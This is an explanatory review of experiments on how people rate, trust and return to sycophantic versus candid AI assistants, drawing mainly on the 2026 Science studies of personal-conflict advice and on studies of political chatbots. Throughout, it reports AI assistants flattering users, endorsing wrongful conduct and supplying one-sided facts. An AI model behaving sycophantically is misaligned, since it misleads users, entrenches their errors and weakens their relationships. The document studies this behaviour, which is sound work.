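# How users rate, trust and return to sycophantic versus candid AI assistants

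## What the experiments compare and what participants rate

AI assistants such as ChatGPT tend to agree with their users, take their side and praise them, often more than the facts or the users' conduct warrant. Researchers call this sycophancy, and since about 2024 they have run experiments in which people use either a sycophantic assistant or a more candid one and then rate it. The results conflict. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people who asked about personal conflicts trusted the sycophantic assistant more, while *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) found that people answering factual questions trusted it less.

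Both findings may well be right. The two experiments differ in what the assistant did to please users, which assistant it was compared with, and what the researchers counted as trust.

### Forms of sycophancy

In ordinary English, a sycophant is someone who insincerely flatters the powerful in the hope of gaining by it. Research on AI has mostly dropped the motive. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) review 70 papers and treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, since experimenters can seldom observe any intention behind it. Sycophancy in this sense means agreement, validation or praise beyond what is warranted, which covers some very different behaviours.

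Suppose a man writes to an assistant: "I put my sister's cast-iron pan through the dishwasher, which is perfectly safe for cast iron. She got upset, so I told her off in front of her friends. People are far too precious about cookware." A dishwasher strips the pan's protective layer and lets it rust, so the reply "Yes, dishwashers are fine for cast iron" is factual sycophancy, which means agreeing with a false claim that anyone can check. The reply "You were right to put her in her place" endorses his action, and "I think so too, people fuss far too much over their pans" echoes his opinion. "You have a rare gift for seeing through nonsense" praises him personally, and an assistant could add it to any of these replies, or even to a correct one about rust.

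Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image, where there is usually no right answer to check. An assistant can do this even while disagreeing with the user. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the assistant assures her that she did what was right for her, it contradicts her and validates her at the same time. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, distinguish what an assistant says from how it says it. They call a shift of its stated opinion towards the user's "stance adaptation", and they vary this separately from its demeanour, which is either complimentary or neutral. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates praise of the person, the effort and the result, so that "you must be so smart" and "that's a strong, nuanced answer" count as different kinds of praise.

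The standard for calling an answer sycophantic depends on whether it concerns a fact, someone's conduct or an opinion. For factual claims, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally, which excludes errors due to ignorance. Conduct has no comparable right answer, so for their written scenarios Cheng and colleagues used the verdicts of a Reddit forum whose readers judge whether a poster behaved badly. Opinions are harder still. One approach, used in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), is to check whether the model first takes a neutral position and then adopts the user's as its own. Even then, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that it is difficult to tell sycophancy from personalisation, the fitting of an answer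 to the particular user.

Sycophancy can also be tacit. An assistant that simply helps the man draft a curt message to his sister has accepted his account of the quarrel without saying so. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to judge descriptions of this kind. The experts mostly recognised slanted information as sycophantic, whether the slant was open or tacit. But when the behaviour concerned the user as a person, they mostly recognised only open forms, such as unwarranted praise. An assistant that one researcher treats as non-sycophantic may therefore seem mildly sycophantic to another.

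### What the sycophantic assistant is measured against

An average trust rating of 5.6 out of 7 for a sycophantic assistant means little by itself, so experimenters compare it with the rating from a comparison arm, the group of participants whose assistant behaves differently. "Candid" is a convenient word for that other assistant, but it can cover quite different behaviors, as the possible replies to the man with the pan show.

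| Comparison arm | A possible reply |
|---|---|
| Disapproving | "You were wrong to scold her, and you owe her an apology." |
| Challenging | "It was her pan. Could she have had good reason to be upset?" |
| Balanced | "Some people see a pan as a tool and others as an heirloom, and both have a point." |
| Neutral | "You felt she overreacted; she may have felt you were careless. People see such things differently." |
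| "Objective" | "Dishwashers do damage cast iron, so her complaint was fair." |
| Default | Whatever the commercial model produces without special instructions, perhaps some sympathy and a gentle correction. |

The *Science* experiments of Cheng and colleagues used a disapproving arm. In the live-chat version, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe it in the preprint of the same title, one assistant had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A gap between these two contains the pleasure of being backed and also the displeasure of being condemned. Write S, N and D for the average ratings of a sycophantic, a neutral and a disapproving assistant. Then

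S − D = (S − N) + (N − D).

If participants rated a sycophantic assistant 5.6, a neutral one 5.4 and a disapproving one 5.0, affirmation would account for only 0.2 of the 0.6-point gap between the sycophantic and disapproving assistants, and disapproval for the other 0.4. An experiment without a neutral assistant can't separate these effects. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as tacit approval. That is a fair difficulty, and it also seems to suggest that people would rate neutral replies closer to sycophantic ones than to disapproving ones, in which case much of the gap would come from the disapproval.

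*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one to isolate the effect of affirmation. The neutral assistant offers several perspectives without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing. Two of the five studies add a challenging assistant that questions the user's views and offers counterarguments. All the assistants share the same instructions on tone and formatting. Sun and Wang's balanced assistant is similar to the neutral one, but it keeps giving both sides after the user has stated an opinion, and the user can see that its position has not changed.

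The "objective" assistant in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, point out flaws in the user's reasoning, hold its position unless the user brought new evidence or a valid argument, and remain respectful. Unlike a disapproving assistant, it can agree with a user who is right, so what participants experience depends partly on what they say.

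Naveed and Fain also included a default arm, the same model with no instruction about how agreeable to be. Comparing against this arm can help show whether making an existing product more flattering would please its users more. But a default assistant is already somewhat sycophantic, as Naveed and Fain confirmed with published tests, so the comparison measures only the effect of additional flattery. Carro also used a default assistant, the standard ChatGPT, for comparison. Carro's participants, however, were asking questions with known answers, so an assistant built to agree with their guesses differed from the default in accuracy as much as in agreeableness.

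*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) defines five levels of validation: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. On this scale, the disapproving and challenging assistants belong at the bottom and the balanced one near neutral. A default assistant probably sits around the middle, though this will vary with the model and the topic. If people like some warmth but dislike gushing, ratings would rise with validation up to a point and then fall. An experiment comparing the top level with the bottom might then find that sycophancy raises trust, while one comparing the top with the middle might find that it lowers trust, even with the same people and the same questionnaire.

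### What participants rate

The simplest outcome is response quality, which Cheng and colleagues measured with a single question on a scale from 1 to 7. Satisfaction is a judgment of the interaction, and a person may well enjoy a conversation that contained poor advice. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately, with one question on the quality of the information and others on how satisfying, pleasant, enjoyable and exciting it would be to talk with the chatbot.

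The *Science* experiments measured trust with the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire that can be applied to humans, robots and even animals and that Malle and Ullman (2023) describe in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT*. It gives separate scores for performance trust, the belief that the assistant is capable and reliable, and moral trust, the belief that it is honest and has integrity. Cheng and colleagues used four items for performance trust (dependable, capable, consistent, meticulous) and six for moral trust (moral, truthful, considerate, has integrity, genuine, has goodwill). Because the moral items include "considerate" and "has goodwill" as well as "truthful", a flattering assistant could score higher on the first two and lower on the third, leaving its average about the same. Other researchers use shorter scales that combine the two kinds of trust, such as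 Yu and Rau's average of trustworthiness, honesty and reliability ratings. Results reported as "trust" in two papers may therefore measure somewhat different beliefs.

Return intention is a participant's stated likelihood of using the assistant again, usually for similar questions. Participants can state an intention without acting on it, so this measure doesn't show whether anyone came back. Choosing among assistants requires slightly more of them. In one of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, each participant talked briefly with three unlabelled assistants and picked one to continue with. This choice shows which assistant a participant preferred but not how strongly, because even someone who liked or disliked all three had to pick one.

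Demonstrated trust is trust inferred from behaviour. Carro required participants to consult the assistant on a first question and let them choose whether to consult it on two more. Participants showed trust by consulting it and then following its answer. Because they had already written down their own answers, an assistant designed to agree would mostly repeat those answers, and following it would look much like ignoring it. Whether participants chose to consult it is therefore more informative than whether they followed its answer.

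People's questionnaire answers may not match their behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) distinguishes trust, an attitude best measured by questions, from reliance, which is a behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly.

Suppose the assistant tells the man with the pan that he was right and his sister was fussing. He enjoys this and rates his satisfaction 6 out of 7. He would gladly bring it his next family quarrel, so his return intention is also 6. He finds it articulate and competent, so his performance trust is 5. But he half suspects that it would have told his sister the same thing, so his moral trust is 3. When he later wants to know whether a mushroom from the garden is safe to eat, he asks a neighbour instead, so his demonstrated trust on that question is zero. These responses don't contradict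 one another. Someone whom a disapproving assistant has just told to apologise might instead report high moral trust and low return intention.

It also matters whose conversation participants are rating. In some experiments, people discuss their own affairs in a live chat. In others, they read a scenario and a ready-made reply. Rehani and colleagues had participants read a conversation between "A" and "B" and rate B. Reading praise for a stranger is a different experience from being praised, and excessive praise is perhaps easier to notice when it is directed at someone else.

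### Designs and statistics

Most of these experiments randomly assign participants to assistants. The groups then differ only by chance in age, temperament or fondness for AI, so a difference in ratings too large to be chance can be attributed to the assistants. In a between-subjects design, each participant uses one assistant and can compare it only with other chatbots they remember. In a within-subjects design, each participant uses several. This largely cancels out differences between people, but the contrast may make flattery easier to notice. Researchers shuffle the order so that no assistant always comes first.

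Participants usually answer on Likert scales, which are numbered, for example, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Researchers commonly average the numbers as though the steps between them were equal, which is a simplification. Carro's trust questionnaire uses the opposite direction, with 1 for strong agreement and 5 for strong disagreement, so a lower number means more trust on most items.

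Return to the invented averages of 5.6 for a sycophantic assistant and 5.0 for a disapproving one, and say that individual ratings have a standard deviation (their typical spread around the average) of 1.5. The difference is 0.6 scale points. Cheng and colleagues report such differences as β, a coefficient from a regression, the statistical model that estimates the effect of the assigned assistant. Many psychologists reserve β for a standardised coefficient; in the *Science* experiments it is in scale points. Cohen's d divides the difference by the spread:

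d = (5.6 − 5.0) / 1.5 = 0.4.

Cohen's d makes differences on a seven-point scale comparable with those on a five-point one. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 in favor of the sycophantic assistant means that a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would rate it higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group rates theirs about 61% of the time, and lower about 39% of the time.

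A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty from sampling. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. With 200 people in each group, the interval here runs from about 0.3 to 0.9 points, and with 50 in each, from just above zero to about 1.2. An interval that excludes zero is evidence of a difference. Because a small experiment can easily miss a modest preference, an interval that includes zero does not show that participants like the two assistants equally.

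Some researchers also report a difference as a percentage of the comparison arm's average. These percentages should be read with caution because they depend on how the scale is numbered. On a scale from 1 to 7, an increase from 5.0 to 5.6 is a 12% rise. If the same responses were numbered from 0 to 6, the averages would be 4.0 and 4.6, a 15% rise.

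## Advice on personal conflicts: the 2026 Science experiments

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments in which 2,405 people in the United States got advice about a quarrel from an assistant that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. They preregistered all three, filing their planned analyses in advance. They numbered the experiments 2a, 2b and 3 because study 1 tested eleven AI models without participants. The October 2025 preprint covers only 2a and 3, with 1,604 people, but its appendices contain the scenarios, the assistants' instructions and the full regressions, and some of this material changes what the published figures mean.

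The sycophantic assistant had the higher average on every rating in all three experiments. The table gives its lead in scale points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Rating | Study 2a (written scenarios, machine-like style) | Study 2b (written scenarios, "human" or "AI" source) | Study 3 (live chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response quality | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
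| Performance trust | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Moral trust | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Return intention | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

On average, participants rated the sycophantic assistant's response quality about 9 to 15% higher than the disapproving assistant's. For studies 2a and 3, Cheng and colleagues also report that the sycophantic assistant scored 6 to 8% higher on performance trust, 6 to 9% higher on moral trust and 13% higher on return intention.

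Sycophantic replies also led participants to judge themselves more in the right, by 1.03 to 2.07 points, and made them less willing to make amends, by 0.49 to 1.34 points. When these participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproving replies.

### Warm and machine-like replies

Each of the 804 participants in study 2a read one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum, imagined being the person who had posted it, and then read a reply. Cheng and colleagues had picked posts where the forum judged the poster to be in the wrong but OpenAI's GPT-4o sided with the poster. In one, a man tells his parents and then his siblings at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had miscarried three weeks earlier, finds out and spends the rest of Christmas crying. In another, a woman gives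 designer presents to her cousin's teenage daughter and upsets the girl's mother, who had spent less.

The sycophantic replies were GPT-4o's own. For the disapproving ones, the team had GPT-4o argue for the opposite verdict in its usual style, using the Reddit commenter's reasons. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in the casual tone of a close friend. Each dilemma therefore had a sycophantic and a disapproving reply, both in warm and machine-like versions, and each participant saw one of the four. Before giving any ratings, participants wrote down their impression of the reply and composed a message to the other person in the dispute.

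The leads shown above for study 2a hold only for the machine-like replies. Cheng and colleagues fitted a regression with an interaction term, which measures how much the sycophantic assistant's lead changes when the style becomes warm:

lead with warm replies = lead with machine-like replies + interaction

For return intention, this gives 0.83 − 0.57 = 0.26. The same calculation can be done for each rating using the regressions in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues.

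| Rating | Lead, machine-like | Interaction | Lead, warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response quality | 0.64 | −0.42 | 0.22 |
| Performance trust | 0.47 | −0.38 | 0.09 |
| Moral trust | 0.61 | −0.63 | −0.02 |
| Return intention | 0.83 | −0.57 | 0.26 |

Among warm replies, the sycophantic assistant had no lead in moral trust, and its other leads were small. If the warm groups were about as variable as the machine-like ones, each figure in the last column has a margin of error of a third to two-fifths of a point either way, and none is clearly different from zero. Averaged over the two styles, the lead in return intention is about 0.54 points, which comes to 13%. The 0.83-point lead among machine-like replies would be nearly 20% on its own.

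The published article reports an interaction of −0.57 for moral trust. The preprint's regressions list that number, with the same confidence interval, for return intention, and list −0.63 for moral trust. This looks like a copying error, but it matters little because adding either number to 0.61 gives a total near zero. More importantly, only the moral-trust interaction remained significant after the published correction for testing several outcomes. Its confidence interval in the preprint runs from −1.16 to −0.10, so the true shrinkage could be small.

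Warmth closed the gap in moral trust by raising trust in the disapproving assistant by 0.41 points and, it seems, lowering trust in the sycophantic one a little, by about 0.2. In the machine-like disapproving reply to the expectant father, the assistant tells him that his actions were "poorly thought out" and that such insensitivity probably helps explain why his sister-in-law isn't close to the family. In the warm version, it still finds him in the wrong, but it grants that he probably meant no harm and expresses confidence that he will do better next time. The warm version is friendlier in wording and also condemns him less. Part of the sycophantic assistant's lead among machine-like replies is therefore probably due to the harshness of the disapproving ones. The slight drop for warm sycophantic replies is less certain, though it resembles the clash Sun and Wang found between compliments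 and a shifting opinion.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that tone can "modestly influence" how people perceive the assistant. That seems too weak for moral trust in this experiment, because a friendly tone removed the sycophantic assistant's entire lead. However, one set of written replies is too little to generalise from. In study 3, both assistants had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, and the sycophantic one still led by 0.45 points on moral trust.

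### "Human" and "AI" advice

Study 2b reused the machine-like replies with 801 new participants. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from another person and the others that it came from an AI system, although AI had produced all the replies.

The "human" label raised every rating: moral trust by 1.09 points (0.71 to 1.47), return intention by 0.67 (0.26 to 1.08), response quality by 0.64 (0.30 to 0.99) and performance trust by 0.56 (0.22 to 0.90). Its effect on moral trust was larger than sycophancy's (0.68). This makes sense because participants rated moral trust by whether the adviser was genuine and had goodwill and integrity. People may well find a text just as competent when they think a machine wrote it, yet hesitate to credit the machine with goodwill. Despite this hesitation, participants preferred the sycophantic replies even though they knew, or thought they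 knew, where the replies came from.

Telling chatbot users that they are talking to an AI will not necessarily lower their trust. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 2,610 people a live chat with a sycophantic assistant modelled on the one in study 3. Some saw a banner above the chat stating that the chatbot was AI and not human, but none of their ratings differed detectably from those of people who saw no banner. Study 2b compared a machine with a person, whereas chatbot users presumably already know they are talking to a machine, so the banner told them nothing new.

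Cheng and colleagues also report that participants frequently called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, participants in each experiment wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI after reading its replies or chatting with it, and GPT-4o labelled whether these mentioned objectivity or lack of bias. About 7% of participants mentioned either after sycophantic advice and 8% after disapproving advice, not a significant difference.

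Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the university's own account of the research, takes the similar rates as a sign that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The count cannot support that conclusion, because more than nine in ten participants did not mention objectivity, and their silence could mean anything. A participant might also notice that an assistant is agreeable and still think it fair, especially if she believes she was in the right. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, tells Stanford that users are aware of models' flattery but not of its effect on them. The safer conclusion is that some people describe a sycophantic assistant as objective, about as often as people describe a disapproving one that way.

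### Live chats about real conflicts

To qualify for study 3, participants had to recall a conflict of their own that was "very similar" to one of four examples, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner, or leaving a sibling off the guest list for a small party. Of 1,713 recruits, 881 did not qualify and another 32 failed an attention check, which left 800. Each described the conflict to a version of GPT-4o and talked with it for eight turns, steering the conversation as they liked. Both the sycophantic and the disapproving versions were instructed not to suggest any course of action, such as apologising, unless the user asked about it.

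Besides giving a different verdict, the disapproving assistant mentioned the other person more often and was much more likely to bring up how that person might have seen things. The sycophantic assistant raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages. Participants still rated the disapproving assistant lower, which suggests that they were not mainly looking for an outside view of the conflict.

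Most participants still seem to have found the assistant that spent eight turns faulting their conduct reasonably good, and the one that defended it somewhat better. The preprint's regressions imply that the disapproving assistant averaged about 5.3 out of 7 for response quality and 4.8 for return intention, compared with about 5.8 and 5.4 for the sycophantic one.

The preprint also has regressions that adjust for personality, demographics, use of AI and general attitudes to AI. These adjustments reduce the lead in performance trust from 0.43 to 0.30 points and the lead in moral trust from 0.45 to 0.31. The unadjusted leads are probably the better estimates, because participants were randomly assigned to an assistant and stated their attitudes to AI after the chat. A pleasant chat may have improved those attitudes, in which case adjusting for them would remove part of the effect being measured.

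### The size of the preference

A lead of 0.61 points in return intention is hard to picture without knowing how much people's answers vary. The published confidence interval and the sample size are enough for an approximation. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the standard error is

(0.88 − 0.33) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.14.

The preprint gives 0.141 for a regression that also adjusts for the type of conflict, which is a reassuring check. If the 800 participants split evenly into groups of 400, and if ratings vary equally in both groups, the standard error equals the standard deviation multiplied by √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 0.071. Hence

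standard deviation ≈ 0.14 / 0.071 ≈ 2.0
d ≈ 0.61 / 2.0 ≈ 0.3.

Now pick one user of each assistant at random. If ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that the user of the sycophantic assistant gives the higher rating is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value:

Φ(0.3 / 1.41) ≈ Φ(0.21) ≈ 0.59 (0.586 before rounding).

So the chance is about 59%, compared with 50% for two identical assistants. This is an approximation, not a figure Cheng and colleagues report. Ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 7, so some pairs will tie, and the 59% counts each tie as half a win. With ties counted separately, the user of the sycophantic assistant would give the higher rating in about half of all pairs, the lower rating in about a third, and the same rating in about one in seven.

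The same calculation gives a d of about 0.3 for the other ratings in study 3, and about 0.4 for return intention among the machine-like replies of study 2a. By the usual convention, these are small to medium effects. A company that compares versions of a model by average ratings from many users would easily detect a preference of this size. But it is a weak guide to any one user's preference, since a large minority of pairs show the opposite result.

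### The disapproving assistant as a yardstick

All of these leads were measured against a disapproving assistant, so they reflect both the appeal of support and the unpleasantness of blame. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral arm because "neutral" replies often come across as approval, and some of the preprint's data fit this explanation. When two trained annotators sorted replies from commercial models as non-affirming, openly affirming, implicitly affirming or neutral, they agreed on only 49% and mostly disagreed over whether a reply was implicitly affirming or neutral. They agreed on 84% when the choice was only between non-affirming and openly affirming.

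That is a good reason not to base a measure of sycophancy on the distinction between neutral and implicitly affirming replies. It is a weaker reason to leave neutral replies out of an experiment on ratings, because researchers can show people an even-handed reply, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and record how they rate it, even if some take it as approval.

Another problem with Study 3 is that much of the disapproval was probably undeserved. According to the preprint, the team deliberately sought ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts in which reasonable arguments could support either party. Yet the disapproving assistant had to treat the user's conduct as morally unacceptable, whatever the details. Someone who left a sibling off a guest list to keep a party small, and is then told this was indefensible, has good reason to doubt the assistant's judgment. The live chat therefore compares unearned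 approval with unearned blame, when an honest adviser would often have given neither. The written scenarios are better in this respect because their disapproving replies agreed with the forum's verdict.

The sycophantic assistant was fairly typical. Cheng and colleagues took the conversations from study 3 and had uninstructed models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, supply the next reply at each turn. These models endorsed users at rates close to those of the sycophantic assistant and far above those of the disapproving one. In effect, the live-chat experiment estimates how ratings would change if a company replaced an ordinary 2025 chatbot with a stern one. It does not show whether making the ordinary chatbot even more flattering would raise ratings.

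The *Science* experiments did not test a moderately supportive assistant, and there is some evidence that this matters. Yu and Rau had about a thousand people read work or personal conflicts followed by replies at five levels of validation, from critical to effusive. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation at first and then fell. Each participant read several conflicts and replies, which may have made the effusive ones stand out more than they would in ordinary use. But if the pattern is roughly right, a moderately supportive assistant might have scored higher than both of those in the *Science* experiments.

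The ratings could reflect participants' belief that the assistant was right, rather than enjoyment of flattery. A woman who sincerely believes she treated her sister well may rate an assistant that agrees with her as more capable simply because she thinks it reached the correct conclusion. Cheng and colleagues suggest that affirmation is psychologically rewarding and that the reward turns into trust, which is also plausible. Both explanations would lead to the same ratings here. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to know what participants thought of their own conduct before they received any advice, and ideally to include some who thought they had behaved badly.

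The paper's title states that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence". The evidence is the trust ratings and one question about how likely participants would be to use the assistant again for similar problems. Participants had no chance to return, and every live chat ended after eight turns, so the experiments could not measure longer or more frequent use. People who were becoming dependent would probably report a higher intention to return, but so would people who had any agreeable experience.

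### Published criticism and the authors' reply

In July 2026 *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, about the paper. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect on trust but raises questions about method and interpretation. In the main ones, quoted in Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng suggests that highly rated online comments and expert answers may be a poor guide to how people respond to one another in real life, where humans flatter too, and that a less sycophantic assistant might also seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

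The point about human comparisons applies to study 1. On general advice questions, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of the replies that took a clear side, while the human advisers (Reddit commenters and professional columnists) did so in 39%. The gap might well have been smaller if the models had been compared with the user's friends. In their response, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers accept that no single human baseline is right for a system that people use as an adviser, an editor or an assistant. They defend using outsiders with no stake in the conflict on the grounds that many people expect AI to be neutral, and they note that judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. None of this affects the ratings in studies 2a, 2b and 3, which compared two assistants.

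Meng's worry about empathy is relevant to the ratings. The team answers, in a passage that Simanaitis quotes, that study 2a separated sycophancy from a warm, friendly style and that the style "does not account for the observed effects". This is right for participants' judgments of their own conduct, which hardly depended on style, but much less convincing for trust, since the sycophantic assistant's lead in moral trust disappeared when the replies were warm. That result partly eases Meng's worry, because at least in written scenarios, an assistant could warmly tell people they were wrong and earn about as much moral trust as one that warmly told them they were right.

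*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) raises a related problem about tone, though it concerns the social sycophancy indicators in ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark by Cheng and others, rather than these experiments. When the researchers rewrote human comments on Reddit conflicts to sound more receptive to the poster, while keeping their conclusions, the comments scored as more sycophantic. Such a measure could penalise an assistant for disagreeing considerately, the behaviour that did well in study 2a.

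Mikel Galar of the Public University of Navarre, in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily*, calls the evidence solid but would like to see it tested in more diverse samples and settings. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, all in the United States, probably reflect American norms about conflict and apology. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University notes that the interactions were brief. Calacci's own research has found that models tend to become more sycophantic the longer a person uses them. The experiments used single replies and eight-turn chats, so they can't show whether users would keep liking that or begin to find it tiresome.

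## Political conversations: enjoyment, choice and perceived bias

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested how people with opinions on issues such as gun control and abortion respond to a chatbot that agrees with them and to one that argues back. Across three experiments with 3,285 participants, people preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both kinds had instructions to slant the conversation. The *Science* experiments on personal conflicts found no such contrast, but participants there were not asked about objectivity, so it came up only when they mentioned it themselves.

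### Three experiments on four political topics

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,083 people in the United States had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control. For one, the chatbot had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's view. For another, it had instructions to question that view and open the participant up to other perspectives. For the third, it had no special instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the chat, participants rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of it. The researchers also measured how much participants enjoyed the conversation and how biased they thought the chatbot was.

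The second experiment repeated this design with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. It also measured engagement. The third experiment, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It dropped the unprompted chatbot and split the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots into versions that did and did not supply facts. In each experiment, the researchers kept the numbers of Democratic and Republican supporters roughly similar.

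*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with a control group, a sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and a disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Sycophantic chatbots also inflated people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The conversation about pets is a good baseline for attitudes because it shouldn't change anyone's mind about guns. For enjoyment it is a poor baseline, since many people would rather talk about pets than gun control, whichever side the chatbot took. The unprompted chatbot is a more useful middle point for enjoyment because it also discussed gun control.

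### How much the preference establishes

The preference for sycophantic chatbots held up across topics and models, so it is unlikely to reflect some quirk of GPT-4o's manner. But a preference can be consistent without being large. If the first experiment's participants were split evenly, each group had about 270 people, and the standard error of Cohen's d for a comparison of two groups was roughly

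√(2/270) ≈ 0.09.

The lead in the live chats about personal conflicts was a d of about 0.3. A lead of 0.3 here would be more than three standard errors from zero, so experiments of this size would detect even a fairly small preference nearly every time.

Participants' choice of the sycophantic chatbot is stronger evidence than a stated intention to return, but the reason for the choice is less clear. A supporter of universal healthcare might pick the agreeable chatbot because he wants an ally, or because he is tired of arguing about healthcare. In the second case, he might have been just as happy with a chatbot that explained the issue without commenting on his opinion. Choosing a sycophantic chatbot over a disagreeable one therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a participant would choose it over an ordinary one.

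### Validation and one-sided facts

A sycophantic chatbot in a political discussion usually tells the user that she is right and gives her facts that support her side. The third experiment separated the two by having some chatbots validate or disagree without offering facts. These invented replies to someone who supports universal healthcare illustrate the four versions.

| | With facts | Without facts |
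|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | "You're right. Americans spend more on healthcare than people in other rich countries, and they die younger." | "You're right, and you clearly care about people who can't afford treatment." |
| Disagreeable | "I'm not convinced. Patients in Canada often wait months for a hip replacement." | "I'm not convinced. Have you thought about people who are happy with the insurance they have?" |

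Take the right-hand column first. Neither chatbot offers any facts, so a difference between them must come from being validated rather than challenged. Call that difference V. In the left-hand column, one chatbot validates the user and gives facts for her side, while the other challenges her and gives facts against it. If the two influences simply add up, and F is the contribution of the facts, then

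difference without facts = V
difference with facts = V + F.

When the chatbots gave no facts, Iyer reports no difference in attitude extremity between people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot and those who talked to the disagreeable one. When they gave facts, the sycophantic chatbot's users ended up more extreme. The effect of validation (V) was therefore close to zero, and the effect of facts (F) was positive. For enjoyment, Rathje and colleagues conclude that validation, rather than facts, drove the effect.

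The proper test for this comparison is whether the gap with facts is larger than the gap without them, the same kind of interaction test that the *Science* experiments used for warmth. A significant difference in one column and none in the other doesn't prove that the columns differ, because the second result may only just have missed significance. Still, the explanation is plausible. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) argues that sycophancy distorts beliefs by returning responses biased towards what the user already thinks. In its example, a chatbot will probably say yes whether a user asks if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Every fact in such an answer could be true, but a user who took the facts for a fair sample would still be misled.

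People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot because it validated them. If they had liked it mainly for supplying good arguments for their side, its advantage should have shrunk a great deal once it stopped supplying them, but it didn't. This supports the idea that ratings rise because affirmation is rewarding in itself. The *Science* experiments could not separate that explanation from the possibility that people rate an assistant highly because they think it reached the right conclusion. The support is partial because a chatbot that validates without facts still agrees with the user, who may still think it has good judgment, and because enjoyment isn't the same as trust in the chatbot's competence.

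The third experiment had no neutral political chatbot, so "validation drove enjoyment" could mean that people liked being praised, disliked being contradicted, or both.

It would also be worth testing a chatbot that affirms the user as a person and then gives her the main facts on both sides, a combination the experiment left out. If people enjoy the sycophantic chatbot because it validates them, and become more extreme because its facts are slanted, they should enjoy this one nearly as much without becoming more extreme. The written replies about personal conflicts give some reason for optimism, since a warm assistant could tell people they were wrong and lose little or no moral trust. But political facts that favour the other side may feel like a challenge, however kindly the chatbot introduces them.

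In the first experiment, the unprompted GPT-4o did not significantly increase attitude extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. Iyer takes this as a sign that the default model did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot. That may be right, but if extremity depends mainly on one-sided facts rather than validation, the result shows only that the model was reasonably even-handed with facts. It could still have been generous with praise and agreement, and users could have enjoyed it for that reason, so attitude change is a poor test of whether a chatbot flatters.

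### What people mean by "biased"

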